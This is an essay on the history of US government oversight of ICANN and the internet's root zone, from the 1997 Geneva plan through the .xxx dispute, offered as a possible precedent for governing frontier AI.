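# US stewardship of the internet's naming system as a precedent for governing frontier AI

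## The internet's shared lists and who kept them

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a non-profit company in California that looks after the internet's master lists of names and numbers. From 1998 to 2016 it did this under contract to the United States government, which then gave up its supervision. In July 2024 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, named ICANN in an op-ed as "another potential model" for the global governance of AI, alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency, a treaty organisation (quoted in Axios, *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*). Whether anything like ICANN could work for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them) depends on what the arrangement was and what sustained it. Understanding both requires knowing how a computer finds an address.

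### One lookup

Computers on the internet reach each other by number. The numbers are hard to remember, and a site's number changes when it moves to another machine, so people use names, which the Domain Name System (DNS) turns into numbers. Suppose someone types www.example.org into a browser. Her computer sends the name to a resolver, a machine that does lookups for many users and is usually run by her internet provider. If the resolver has no stored answer, it works through the name from right to left. It first queries one of the root servers, whose addresses came with the resolver's software, and gets back the addresses of the servers for .org. It then queries one of those for the addresses of the servers for example.org, and one of these gives it the number the browser needs.

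Resolvers usually skip the root because they store answers and reuse them. According to the root server operators' *FAQ*, typically less than 1% of queries require a new contact with the root, and resolvers can keep its answers for up to two days. A short outage of the root would therefore affect few users, and the root matters mainly for the information it contains.

### Why there is one list

The root zone is the single master file that lists every top-level domain (.com, .org, .br) and the servers that answer for it. *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* (Froomkin, 2000), a long legal attack on ICANN, traced the whole quarrel over internet names to "a single small file of computer data". The file then had 252 entries and was kept in Herndon, Virginia. Whoever decides what goes into it decides, in practice, which top-level domains exist. A new domain takes minutes to add and works around the world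 within a day or so. If the editor deleted a country's domain, most of the world would for a time lose access to every name under it.

*IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000), a memo from the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design, gives the engineers' case for having only one such file. A name is useful because one person can pass it to another and it still means the same thing. If two organisations each ran their own root, two people who clicked the same link through different providers could land on different sites. A resolver, the software that looks up names, cannot detect that a name has two definitions or choose between them, so it takes the first answer it gets. Splitting the job, with one authority assigning names with an odd number of characters and another assigning the even ones, would still create a single name space,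 because the two would have to agree on that rule beforehand.

From this the board concluded that a second public root is "not technically feasible". That is a little too strong, because alternative roots existed in 2000, as Froomkin pointed out, and anyone could use one by changing a setting. Few did, because the great majority of name servers ran the same program, BIND, which came with the addresses of the thirteen standard root servers. Froomkin wrote that the official file is authoritative "because the right people use it".

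The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Engineering requires everyone to use the same list, but convention determines which list that is and who edits it. This convention is hard to change. The Internet Architecture Board noted that the root server addresses stored in resolvers never expire and are often years out of date, so moving the world to a new set would be slow even if everybody wanted to. Game theorists call a situation like this a coordination game, in which each party does best by doing what the others do, and an agreement largely enforces itself.

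### How the file changes

The board also asked for "extremely conservative and cautious management" of the root zone, and the procedure for changing it reflects that. Suppose the registry for .org, the organisation that keeps the list of names ending in .org, wants to replace one of its servers. It sends a request to the staff who carry out the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions, for which ICANN is responsible. These functions are the clerical work of keeping the internet's master lists: the root zone, the blocks of numerical addresses and the protocol numbers. Under IANA's *Root Zone Change Request Process* (2013), the staff check that the request is complete, test the new server, ask the domain's registered contacts to agree, and look for any special legal obligations. They then repeat the technical tests in case something has broken in the meantime. If a request would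 transfer the domain to someone else, the staff assess it under separate criteria.

The approved change goes to Verisign, the American company that also runs .com. ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2016) lets Verisign run its own checks. If Verisign finds a fault, ICANN consults the registry and decides whether to go ahead, and Verisign must carry out the decision. Verisign edits the file, signs it cryptographically so that resolvers can detect tampering, publishes it, and alerts the root server operators, who fetch a copy. ICANN must sign Verisign's signing key with a key of its own, so the process ordinarily requires both organisations. Kane, a Verisign executive, writes in *Verisign and ICANN Renew Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* that a new version goes out at least once a day.

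Until 2016, each change also went through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency of the US Commerce Department that supervised ICANN. ICANN's *Simplified Flow Chart for Registry Changes at IANA* shows the staff sending NTIA a package for each one, and Verisign getting its instructions only after NTIA had confirmed that the staff had followed the process. Day to day, US stewardship, meaning the government's contractual oversight of the IANA functions, consisted of this check on procedure, which did not cover the merits of a request. On paper, the government had more power. Froomkin quotes a 1998 amendment to its contract with Network Solutions, which maintained the file before Verisign bought the company. The amendment barred Network Solutions from making or rejecting any change without written direction from a US official.

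The root server operators are a surprisingly mixed group. IANA's *Root Name Servers* lists thirteen lettered servers and twelve operators, since Verisign runs two. Three operators are part of the US government: NASA, the Defense Department and an Army research laboratory. The others are universities, companies and non-profits, including Netnod in Sweden and the WIDE Project in Japan. Each letter now stands for many machines that share an address, and Make Tech Easier (2026) put the total at 2,003 on 11 August 2026.

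These operators have no say over the file's contents and have promised to serve it unaltered to everyone. Their FAQ warns that they may politely decline or ignore requests to block a country. Hardly any of this rests on law. Jon Postel, the computer scientist who then ran the IANA functions, recruited operators in the late 1980s without contracts or payment, according to *Governance of the DNS root zone* (2025), a blog post from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry. The University of Maryland has published notes from a meeting that settled on three new servers. Maryland got one largely because it could serve four of the networks of the day equally well, and attendees nominated NASA's Ames centre in its absence. The operators still bear their own costs, and as of September 2025 there was no procedure for adding or removing one. *Governance of the DNS root zone* describes the arrangement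 as unlikely to last, though it concedes that the system has worked.

### What the lists leave alone

Decisions about the root zone affect little of what people usually mean by the internet. The root zone is a file that holds the names of top-level domains and the addresses of servers. Its editors do not decide what a website publishes, whether a program is safe to run, what a company may sell across a border, or who lays the cables. The file's signature proves that nobody altered it in transit, but not that the site a user reaches is legitimate.

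To avoid the politics of deciding which countries get a two-letter domain, the IANA staff follow a list of country codes from the International Organization for Standardization, a private standards body. When Palestinians wanted .ps, they first had to get the code onto that list. The standards body added it in October 1999, after the United Nations' statisticians had put "Occupied Palestinian Territory" on their own list, and the IANA staff then certified that .ps belonged in the root.

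Froomkin thought, with good reason, that control of the root gave more power than this suggests. A registry that is missing from the root file is nearly invisible to internet users, so whoever keeps the file can attach conditions to a listing. ICANN had already required anyone registering a name under .com to publish a name, telephone number and postal address, and to accept arbitration if a trademark holder complained. Froomkin wrote that the same power could in theory be used to control content, though in 2000 he saw no sign that anyone intended this. If Washington deleted an enemy's domain in wartime, he expected this to work once at most, because the root servers abroad would stop copying the American file. The root is a control point, meaning a resource that everyone needs and a few people control, through which rules can be enforced, but it remains one only while its holders do not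 frighten the people who rely on it.

### Before ICANN

The United States did not set out to own the internet's shared lists. *Host Tables, Top Level Domain Names and the Origin of Dot Com* (Feinler, 2010) gives the best account of the early years, because Feinler ran the office that kept one of them. From the early 1970s her Network Information Center, at the Stanford Research Institute in California, kept the host table. This was a plain text file with the name and address of every computer on the Arpanet, the military research network from which the internet grew. Postel kept a different list, of the numbers that protocols use. He and Vinton Cerf published the first version in 1972 at the University of California, Los Angeles. He took it to Stanford in 1974 and to the University of Southern California in 1977. Defence money paid for both lists, but after 1975 it came from two agencies,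 one for research and one for operations.

By the early 1980s the host table had grown too big for small machines to store. Paul Mockapetris, who worked in Postel's group, designed the DNS to replace it and published the specification in 1983. Postel's group managed the experimental root zone and allocated addresses until 1987, when both jobs moved to Feinler's office and she took him on as a consultant. Postel was the most trusted of several people who kept lists, not the lone record-keeper of popular accounts, and they mostly settled things by talking to each other.

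Feinler's office also proposed the general categories .com, .edu, .gov, .mil and .org, mainly to avoid arguments over which organisations deserved their own top-level domain. The network had almost no commercial sites at the time, and the business category, which was nearly named .bus, was an afterthought.

In 1991 the government opened the Stanford contract to competitive bidding, and Network Solutions took over the work on names. From January 1993 it registered names and maintained the root zone under a cooperative agreement with the US government, at first through the National Science Foundation. Registering names, once clerical work, became a business. By Froomkin's figures, Network Solutions registered almost two million new names in 1998, and by April 1999 buyers had taken all but about 2,000 of the 25,000 most common English words. Companies fought over names that matched their trademarks,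 and other people wanted new top-level domains to sell. Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in these disputes, told Hendrix (2025), in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, that the computer scientists in charge were technically excellent but found themselves making policy about markets and trademarks.

Froomkin argued that the US government had become the de facto ruler of the DNS because it paid the people who ran the system, though it barely used this power and for a long time may not have known about it.

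### Hegemons, treaties and private bodies

An influential claim in international relations is that open international systems need a hegemon, a state strong enough to set up and sustain international rules largely by itself. Everybody gains from open trade or a common network, including countries that contribute nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. On this view, only a state that gains enough to justify supporting the system alone will do so, and the system decays when that state weakens or loses interest. Critics answer that once the rules exist, the members may keep them going together because each would lose by leaving.

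The early internet fits the claim well because American defence and science budgets paid to invent the system and to run it while it was small. The later record fits less well. The root server operators, some of them outside the United States, have covered their own costs since the late 1980s, so money cannot have been the main thing the system needed from Washington in the 1990s. It lacked someone whose decision about a disputed entry others would accept.

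Several kinds of body can supply that. In a treaty body, or intergovernmental body, states make the decisions. Some governments wanted to put one such body, the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, in charge of internet names. The International Atomic Energy Agency, Altman's other model, is also a treaty body. A private body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, answers to its members or to its own rules, and states can choose whether to follow its advice. A private body supervised by one state falls between these two types, and ICANN was in that position from its founding in 1998 until 2016.

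ICANN's supporters prefer the phrase "multistakeholder governance", which describes who takes part in making the rules. Firms, engineers, civil society groups and governments all do, and governments do not have the final say. A single state can still oversee such a body, and other governments objected that the US oversaw ICANN. In Mueller's paraphrase of their complaint, the Americans advertised a private, multistakeholder organisation "but you've got a government on top of it".

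## How Washington set up ICANN, 1997–2000

In the mid-1990s the engineers who kept the internet's lists tried to reform the naming system themselves. Network Solutions was the only company that could register names under .com, .net and .org, and from September 1995 it charged $50 a year per name. In May 1996 Postel proposed up to 50 competing registries, each with the sole right to register names in up to three new top-level domains, which could have added 150 entries to the root zone. After other engineers attacked the plan, he revised it, and in June the board of the Internet Society, a non-profit association of internet professionals, endorsed it in principle. Agreement went no further, according to NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998). This US government policy statement, known as the White Paper, eventually set out who should run the system.

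### The Geneva plan

In September 1996 Postel's office and the Internet Society set up a committee to break the deadlock. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and trademarks, took part. The committee proposed seven new generic top-level domains, which are domains like .com that belong to no country. Postel would have given each new domain to a single company, but the committee wanted many registrars, the companies that sell names to the public, to share all seven. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Advocates Sign Global Accord on Internet Domain Names* (1997), a lottery would pick 28 new registrars, who would each pay $20,000. Anyone who registered a name would have to accept mediation and arbitration if a trademark holder complained. A council with seats for particular interest groups would oversee policy.

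The committee put all this into a memorandum of understanding, which companies could sign as well as governments. Pekka Tarjanne, the head of the ITU, hosted the signing in Geneva, which ended on 1 May 1997. In *Internet Governance*, Tarjanne (1997) called the method "voluntary multilateralism", in which people who agree on a solution sign up to it and the market decides whether they were right. He thought binding international standards had become too slow and too political, and gave the example of a data format whose size was the average of two rival proposals. He also admitted that the ITU had neglected the internet and needed to catch up. Satyendra (1997) counted 150 delegates. About 50 organisations had said beforehand that they would sign and about 80 did, according to Crocker (1997), in *a view of Geneva meeting*, written that morning.

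The plan Washington rejected was therefore not a treaty and bound no state. The ITU's formal job was to keep and circulate the list of signatories. That June, Tarjanne told the ITU's council that he had taken on this job on his own initiative (ITU, *Secretary-General's Remarks*, 1997).

Even so, the Clinton administration objected. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in the week of the signing that the United States "has concerns" about the committee's authority to carry out the plan, and that it would stay neutral for now. But on 2 May an unnamed official told Vesely (1997, *US Seeks Alternative Domain Name Plan*) that the administration had already directed a working group to amend the system. The official described the role given to a UN-linked body as a central problem.

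Other objections had less to do with the UN. Two groups of internet access providers wanted more room for the market. Network Solutions, which stood to lose its monopoly, called the plan too bureaucratic. The Commerce Department later listed further complaints, including a rushed timetable and a process dominated by engineers, though it also praised the drafters for their flexibility. The plan gave governments a small role, and some critics wanted them to have none. The European Commission held back because it thought its member countries had too little say, which was nearly the opposite of Washington's reason.

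In October 1997 a spokesman for the chairman of a House science subcommittee said the committee would draft a law to stop the Commerce Department if it recommended "going offshore" (Vesely, 1997, *Congress May Legislate Domain Names*). The signatories had no good answer to these objections, because their seven new domains would work only once they were in the root zone, and the company that edited the root zone worked for the US government.

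### The Framework for Global Electronic Commerce

On 1 July 1997 President Clinton released *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the administration's general policy for online business. The White House summarized its approach as "For electronic commerce to flourish, the private sector must continue to lead." The administration argued that public money had helped to start the internet but private companies had driven its growth, and that markets would bring lower prices and new services more readily than a regulated industry would. In an accompanying directive, published in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), Clinton told federal agencies to encourage industry to regulate itself.

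Clinton ordered the secretary of commerce to privatise the domain name system in a way that increased competition and made it easier for other countries to take part in managing it. The department asked for public comments the next day and received more than 430, running to some 1,500 pages. Ira Magaziner, a senior adviser to the president, led the work. He had also been responsible for Clinton's failed health care reform, and Froomkin reports speculation at the time that he hoped to repair his reputation.

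Milton Mueller treats the Framework as the real design for ICANN. In a speech published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), he describes a California non-profit that would exercise authority across borders through private contracts, and only over the coordination of unique names, numbers and standards. He also points out that the founders spoke of "privatization" and never used the word "multistakeholder", which caught on between 2002 and 2005, when supporters had to defend ICANN at a United Nations summit. If he is right, the aim in 1997 was to take governments out of this coordination, and including every interested group was a means to that end.

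### Who could change the root

In 1997 it was unclear who had the power to add a top-level domain. In March the company PGP Media asked Network Solutions to add some 530 of them to the root zone. Network Solutions replied that it had no authority to do so and passed the request to Postel's office. PGP Media sued, alleging a breach of competition law. Network Solutions then asked Postel to confirm that it could change the root zone only at his direction. His office denied any authority over Network Solutions and added that it could not create new top-level domains without consensus in the internet community.

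Network Solutions then asked the National Science Foundation, which held its contract, for permission to take applications for new domains. The agency refused on 25 June and told the company not to add any until the government had finished reviewing its policy. PGP Media eventually lost on every count. Froomkin considered the letters more important than the verdict, because Postel had disclaimed control in writing and the government had exercised it.

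On 28 January 1998, two days before the Commerce Department published its first proposal, Postel again tested who controlled the root. At the time, the other root servers copied the root file from the "A" server, which Network Solutions ran. Postel e-mailed the operators who were independent of both the company and the government and asked them to copy it from his own server instead. He told them the data would be identical and the procedure for changes would stay the same. He called this a small step towards a time when his office would edit and publish the root itself. Most of the operators did as he asked.

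People looking up names would not have noticed the change, but if it had lasted, Postel could have created new top-level domains on his own. His critics accused him of hijacking the internet, or of risking a second, competing root. When Magaziner heard, he told Postel to reverse the change. Postel did, and described the episode as a test. Magaziner later said he had warned Postel of criminal charges, though Froomkin could not tell which law would have applied.

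The root server operators obeyed Postel although no contract required them to, and he in turn obeyed Magaziner, whose legal authority over him was unclear. The government helped run about half of the root servers and had no obvious authority over the rest. It kept control because Postel, the only person who could have challenged it, chose not to.

### The Green Paper and the White Paper

On 30 January NTIA published *Improvement of Technical Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), known as the Green Paper. It was a draft regulation, and a final version would have had the force of law. A new private non-profit corporation would take over the central lists. During the handover the government, working with Postel's office, would add up to five new registries, each with one new top-level domain, and federal rules would set standards for registries and registrars. NTIA proposed a board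 of fifteen: three directors from the regional bodies that hand out blocks of numerical addresses, two engineers, two from the businesses that register names, seven to represent users, and the chief executive. Network Solutions would give up the "A" server when the government told it to.

More than 650 comments arrived by the March deadline, many of them from abroad, including some from governments. Foreign critics objected to incorporating the new body in the United States and to Washington awarding the new domains. The Green Paper also suggested that trademark disputes might go to the courts where a registry or the "A" server was located, and some critics saw this as an attempt to make American trademark law the law of the internet. A few people wanted the UN or the ITU to run the system.

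NTIA retreated in the White Paper of June 1998, a policy statement that the agency said had no mandatory provisions or legal force. The agency dropped the five new domains and left the new corporation to decide about new domains and set the standards for registries and registrars. The World Intellectual Property Organization would run an international consultation on trademark disputes and send its recommendations to the new board. NTIA kept the American headquarters, arguing that the expertise was in the United States and that any other location would draw the same complaint.

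The White Paper also kept the Green Paper's four principles. The first, stability, took priority over the others and meant that the change of management must not interrupt the service or produce competing roots. The second, competition, meant that markets should handle whatever did not need central coordination, such as selling names. The third was that any necessary coordination should be private and "bottom-up", since private bodies were likely to be faster and more flexible than governments. The fourth, representation, meant that management should reflect the variety of the internet's users and where they lived.

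These principles conflict. A body that has to represent everyone is unlikely to move fast. Stability favoured the company that already ran .com, but competition required breaking its hold.

NTIA held that neither national governments nor intergovernmental bodies should take part in managing names and addresses, although each government would keep authority over its own country's domain. Officials could not sit on the board as government representatives, but they could advise it without a vote. This policy ruled out the ITU as manager, but the United States would keep a temporary role supervising the transition. NTIA preferred to finish the transition before 2000 and set 30 September 2000 as the "outside" date, provided that the new corporation was established and stable by then.

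### Postel's corporation

The White Paper invited private parties to come forward and form the corporation. Froomkin calls this "a pious hope", because everyone expected Postel to do it. Postel and Joe Sims, a lawyer at Jones Day, drafted the bylaws and recruited the board behind closed doors. Postel had decided that it would be "silly and counter-productive", in Sims's words, to seat people who had fought over domain names, since they would keep fighting. He and Sims looked for respected outsiders instead. Several turned them down, and Sims recalled that the last director accepted the day before the proposal went to the Commerce Department. Esther Dyson, a magazine publisher and investor who was highly regarded but had little experience of the naming system, became the chair.

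The board's inexperience mattered less as long as Postel was going to be the chief technical officer. He died suddenly on 16 October 1998, when the plans were almost complete, leaving ICANN with a board chosen to lend prestige to his decisions. The operators who had followed his e-mail in January had trusted him personally. That trust did not transfer to a corporation, so ICANN had to get its authority from the Commerce Department.

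### Three agreements

That authority was divided among separate legal instruments. NTIA's *Domain Names*, an index of its documents on the subject, lists three: a memorandum of understanding with ICANN, a purchase order for the IANA functions, and a cooperative agreement with Network Solutions, which by then belonged to Verisign.

In the memorandum of November 1998, the Commerce Department accepted ICANN as the corporation that the White Paper had called for, and ICANN began to make domain name policy. The department's main power under the agreement was to end the relationship and choose another body. Froomkin thought that without the department's recognition, nobody would have paid ICANN any attention after Postel died. Because the agreement ran for a limited term, the department could also ask for changes each time it was extended.

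ICANN took over the IANA functions from Postel's old group in 1999. The purchase order let the US government choose who did this clerical work and check that they followed the procedure, but it did not require ICANN to get American approval for its policies.

The agreement with Network Solutions was the oldest of the three and the most powerful. The National Science Foundation transferred it to the Commerce Department in September 1998. The company needed written direction from a US official for every change to the root zone, so the department could block a new domain even after ICANN had approved it and the staff had processed the request. ICANN was not a party to the contract that gave the department this veto. On paper, the department could also have directed the company to make a change ICANN had not requested.

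ICANN also needed Network Solutions to accept its rules, because the company ran .com, which held most of the world's commercial names. Network Solutions was very reluctant to accept a newcomer as its regulator.

In the White Paper, the government said it expected Network Solutions to recognise the new corporation's role, open its registry to other registrars on equal terms, make commitments on price, and become one competitor among many. The company, ICANN and the Commerce Department did not reach a set of agreements until November 1999. To get them, the department had to press the company hard and accept an extension of the company's monopoly over the .com registry for years to come. ICANN accredited rival registrars to compete in selling names to the public, but Network Solutions alone still kept the list of .com names.

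### Froomkin's dilemma

Froomkin argued that this arrangement was unlawful whether or not ICANN was independent. If ICANN was doing the government's bidding, its rules were federal rules, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make regulations, required public notice, a chance to comment and court review. Froomkin called avoiding these steps "laundering". If ICANN was independent, the government had given a private company power over a vital public resource, along with the job of imposing conditions on everyone who used it. Froomkin argued that this broke the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional limit on handing the government's rule-making power to others.

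His best evidence is the order of events. The Commerce Department first proposed a binding rule, which he argued it had no authority from Congress to make. Several of the statutes it cited let NTIA study, coordinate and recommend, but none let it regulate domain names. The department dropped the rule and issued a nonbinding policy statement. Yet it used that statement to recommend that people registering names publish their contact details and submit to arbitration in cases of cybersquatting, which means registering someone else's trademark in order to sell it back. ICANN then imposed both requirements by contract, and the department's pressure on Network Solutions extended them to everyone with a name in .com.

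Froomkin was not a neutral observer. He disclosed that he had helped found a group that monitored ICANN, had advised on the trademark rules and disagreed with parts of them, and was a director of a firm that worked with one of the approved arbitration providers. He also conceded points to the other side. For example, he thought the department had kept enough distance from ICANN's creation to comply with the law against agencies setting up their own corporations.

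Most of the defence against the charge that Washington delegated lawmaking power can be drawn from the White Paper. NTIA was arranging for someone to take over a narrow technical job that contractors had always done, and it wrote that it was not setting up a system of internet governance. A government that stops doing a job has not necessarily delegated the power to make law. The new body would work like a standard-setting organisation, open to those it affected and with no immunity from competition law, so people it harmed could sue. NTIA also wanted registrants and trademark owners to keep their rights under national law, so arbitration would not be final.

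Whether ICANN coordinated or regulated is an important question. In *ICANN and Internet Governance*, Klein (2002) argued that the naming system supplies everything a government needs. The body that sets policy has authority, the contract each registrant signs serves as law, deletion of the name is the punishment, and the jurisdiction is everyone who has a name. Regulating other conduct would require only a decision to widen the contracts. Klein admitted that this is a simplification, because the names are spread over many databases run by different organisations.

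The defence is strong on protocol numbers and address blocks, where few people care which choice ICANN makes as long as it is consistent. It is much weaker on trademarks, where one side wins and the other loses, and a registrant who dislikes the terms cannot take her .com name to a different authority. Froomkin had the better argument on that part of ICANN's work, at least about accountability. It is much less certain that a court would have accepted his constitutional claim.

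### Electing the board

NTIA proposed an elected board to address worries about accountability. Under the White Paper, the first directors would serve for a fixed period, set up elections open to a broad range of participants, and then stand aside for a time. Two years later the nine original directors were still on the board, along with nine others chosen by groups that ICANN itself had recognised.

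The part of ICANN that dealt with names had seven constituencies. Each sent three delegates to a council, which chose three of ICANN's directors. A single company could belong to as many as four constituencies. Firms that hoped to become registrars could vote before ICANN had accredited them, but firms that hoped to run new registries could not. People who only owned a domain name had no constituency.

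Froomkin wrote that ICANN fought hard to prevent direct elections. In March 2000, Common Cause, an American group that campaigns for accountable government, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, published a study that raised concerns about ICANN's proposals and recommended changes. ICANN did hold a vote that autumn, and Karl Auerbach won the North American seat on its board on 10 October. He had suggested that the root could technically hold as many as a million top-level domains, while the board had not yet added any.

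The resistance had a practical basis. Companies and registries could be identified, but nobody had a list of the world's internet users or knew how to stop a government or a large firm from signing up its own people. Still, a board that picks the groups that choose its members is open to the capture that NTIA had warned against.

### Past the deadline

By the time the target date passed, ten days before Auerbach's election, the Commerce Department had extended its contracts. The White Paper's condition allowed this because the department itself would judge whether ICANN was stable. The Department of Commerce (1999) had told Congress in a July 1999 letter that it still meant to hand responsibility to a private body that no faction could capture. With half the board unelected and Network Solutions barely a year into accepting ICANN's authority, the department could reasonably say that ICANN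 was not yet such a body.

The agreements also made it hard for the department to leave, because ICANN's authority over Network Solutions depended on the department's. If the department had let its agreements lapse in September 2000, Network Solutions would have kept the root zone file, and no one would have been clearly entitled to tell it what to put in. Each time the department supplied authority that ICANN lacked, leaving became harder. In the Green Paper, NTIA had explained the September 2000 date as a compromise between the fear that the government would leave too early and hand the system to an untested body, and the fear that it would never leave.

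Domestic politics also favored keeping American control, given the threat from the House to legislate if the system moved abroad. It is harder to know how much the department liked having a veto. In his Internet Governance Project speech, Mueller calls American control a massive deviation from the intended model. He attributes much of the sixteen-year delay to the difficulty of building a new kind of institution while states fought over it, and says ICANN was a mess for its first twelve years. In 2002 ICANN's second president, Stuart Lynn, declared the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it.

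## The .xxx dispute and the Tunis summit of 2005

In the summer of 2005, thousands of Americans wrote to the Commerce Department to demand that it stop .xxx, a new top-level domain for pornography that ICANN was about to approve. The department had the power to keep the domain out of the root zone. Other governments resented that power and were preparing to challenge it at a United Nations summit in Tunis that November.

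### An application for .xxx

The applicant, ICM Registry, had first applied in 2000 under different owners, as one of 47 applicants in ICANN's first round of new domains. ICANN's staff advised the board to pass it over, partly because it was controversial. The independent panel that later reviewed the case gave the fullest account of what happened next in its declaration, which ICANN (2016) filed as an exhibit in another dispute.

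In 2003 ICANN invited applications for "sponsored" domains. Each would serve a particular community under rules made by an organisation representing it, as with .museum. Applicants had to pass a technical test, a financial test and a sponsorship test, which required a precisely defined community whose members broadly supported the domain. None of the criteria mentioned morality or the content of websites. ICM applied for .xxx in March 2004. Its president, Stuart Lawley, argued that people would know from a .xxx address what they were about to see, that pornography would be easier to filter, and that sites that avoided shady business practices would stand out. Sites would join voluntarily, so pornography would stay on .com as well.

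Outside experts decided that ICM failed the sponsorship test, arguing that people define adult content so differently that nobody could tell which sites belonged to the community. But only two of the ten applicants had passed everything, and the board wanted more domains, so it let the others try again. ICM returned with a trade-press poll of adult websites, in which 57% thought such a domain was a good idea and 22% thought it a horrible one. In April 2005 the chairman of the Governmental Advisory Committee, through which governments advise ICANN's board, wrote that no member had expressed reservations in the committee about any of the applications.

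On 1 June the board voted 6–3 to negotiate a contract with ICM, with two abstentions and four members absent. The later legal fight was largely about what this vote meant. The board had attached conditions when it let some other applicants proceed, such as .jobs, but attached none to ICM. One director wrote on his blog the next day that .xxx had met the criteria, and Vinton Cerf, then ICANN's chairman, told governments much the same in July. Cerf later testified that the board had left sponsorship undecided and meant to use the contract talks to test it.

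### The letter of August 2005

Governments raised the subject when ICANN met in Luxembourg that July. Brazil, Denmark, France and the European Commission complained about how the board had reached its decision or wanted more say in such decisions. The American delegate defended the process, which had been public for years, and pointed out that governments could have spoken up earlier. The committee's final communiqué did not name .xxx.

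The department was already under pressure in Washington. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics critical of US oversight, reviewed 88 pages of documents that ICM had obtained under freedom of information law. Its *Review of Documents Released under the Freedom of Information Act* (2006) describes an adviser at the department asking colleagues in mid-June for "talking points on why this (xxx) is a good thing". Two days later, officials told anti-pornography groups that the department could judge only the technical side of a new domain. Officials also passed on contact details for ICANN's executives so that people could complain there instead, and persuaded CNN and the Associated Press to remove references to the department's role from their stories. The campaign continued anyway, and one official warned that if James Dobson, the head of the conservative group Focus on the Family,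 took up the subject on his morning radio programme, "our mail server may crash". By mid-July the department had received about 4,000 emails, most with identical text.

ICANN posted the draft contract on 9 August and planned to vote on it a week later. On 11 August Michael Gallagher, the head of NTIA, wrote to Cerf. He cited nearly 6,000 letters and emails against .xxx, called the volume unprecedented, and asked the board to allow more time for people to raise their concerns. CBS News reported that he did not urge ICANN to reject the domain.

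The next day Mohamed Sharil Tarmizi, the chairman of the Governmental Advisory Committee, also asked for more time, writing in a personal capacity. ICANN's public list of correspondence (ICANN, 2005) dates his letter 12 August and Gallagher's 15 August, which makes it look as if Tarmizi wrote first. The released emails show that an NTIA official sent Gallagher's letter to Tarmizi and to a dozen countries early on 12 August. Paul Twomey, ICANN's president, later admitted that he had suggested Tarmizi's letter, though he said it only confirmed what the board had already heard in Luxembourg. The Internet Governance Project concluded that ICANN and the department used Tarmizi's letter to hide the American one. That is a hostile reading of their motives, but it fits the dates and Twomey's admission.

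### The board says no

The board put off its vote, and more objections arrived. In September the European Commission asked ICANN to wait until governments had seen the experts' report. A Swedish official wrote that pornography was incompatible with gender equality, and in the same letter praised the plan to make ICANN independent of the US government. By March 2006 the committee reported that several members were "emphatically opposed". Members' demands were hard to reconcile. Britain wanted ICM to monitor everything on .xxx from the first day, with ICANN ready to step in if it failed, while Canada feared that ICANN would become a global regulator of content.

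ICM kept rewriting the contract, offering independent monitors, labels for filtering software and automated scans for child pornography. The board voted the contract down 9–5 in May 2006, considered further drafts, and on 30 March 2007 rejected the whole application, again by 9–5, with Twomey abstaining. The majority doubted that the adult industry supported the domain and thought ICM had not answered the governments' concerns. They also expected complaints about .xxx sites to reach ICANN, which would then have to judge content, a job outside its technical role.

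Susan Crawford, one of the five dissenters, called the resolution "not only weak but unprincipled". She argued that a government that disliked .xxx could order internet providers in its own territory to block it, and that ICANN's whole purpose was to stop governments from using the domain name system as a chokepoint. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor and ICM's expert witness, added that the board's worry about conflicting national laws applied equally to pornography on .com, and that .xxx would be easier to block.

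### How far Washington caused the rejection

Washington was fairly clearly responsible for the delay. A majority of the board had voted to go ahead in June, the negotiations had gone smoothly, and the contract was on the agenda. Without Gallagher's letter, the board would probably have approved it in August. Elizabeth Williams, who had led the experts who marked ICM down on sponsorship, explained in a witness statement why ICANN found the pressure so hard to resist. If ICANN approved a domain and the United States then refused to enter it in the root, people would question ICANN's "authority, competence, and entire reason for existence". The panel saw some indication that department officials had considered refusing, but the department never had to use its veto because ICANN's managers knew it existed.

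The rejection itself is harder to attribute to Washington, because it came nineteen months after the letter and by then there were other reasons for it. Several governments had complained in Luxembourg while the American delegate was still defending the process, and Australia declared its "strong opposition" a month before the final vote. The industry was also divided. In *Letter from Freridge, Free Speech Coalition to Cerf regarding .XXX TLD Application*, Freridge (2005) welcomed the delay on behalf of a trade association with more than 3,000 members. Cerf, who had voted for negotiations, gave growing disagreement within the industry as one reason for changing his mind.

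The Internet Governance Project claims that until March 2006 American officials phoned committee members and urged them to send letters against .xxx. If so, American pressure partly explains some of the foreign objections. But Brazil had objected before Washington did, and Sweden probably needed little persuading. Most likely, Gallagher's letter gave slower governments, and opponents within the industry, time to organise against a domain they would otherwise have been too late to stop.

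### The panel and the reversal

In June 2008 ICM became the first to request an independent review, a procedure ICANN had added to its bylaws in 2002. According to ICANN's *Consideration of the Independent Review Panel Declaration* (2010), three arbitrators held a five-day hearing in Washington in September 2009 and ruled for ICM by 2–1 on 19 February 2010.

ICANN had argued that the panel should defer to any reasonable decision by its board. The arbitrators refused, in a passage Tonkin quoted to his colleagues on ICANN's domain name council in *Independent Review Panel decision regarding .xxx* (2010). Webnames' *Domain Name News* (2010) quotes their main finding, that the board's decision "was not consistent with the application of neutral, objective and fair documented policy". They also held that their ruling was only advisory. On that point, ICANN's lawyers were helped by an earlier statement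 from Beckwith Burr, who negotiated the .xxx contract for ICM. She had previously been the Commerce Department official most closely involved in setting up ICANN, and had once written that such decisions would not be binding.

So ICANN could have ignored the ruling. Instead, following the timetable in ICANN (2010), its staff investigated ICM again and negotiated a new contract, and the board checked it against the governments' advice. The board approved the contract in March 2011, almost six years after the vote to negotiate. The Commerce Department could still have vetoed the domain's addition to the root zone, but it let the domain through.

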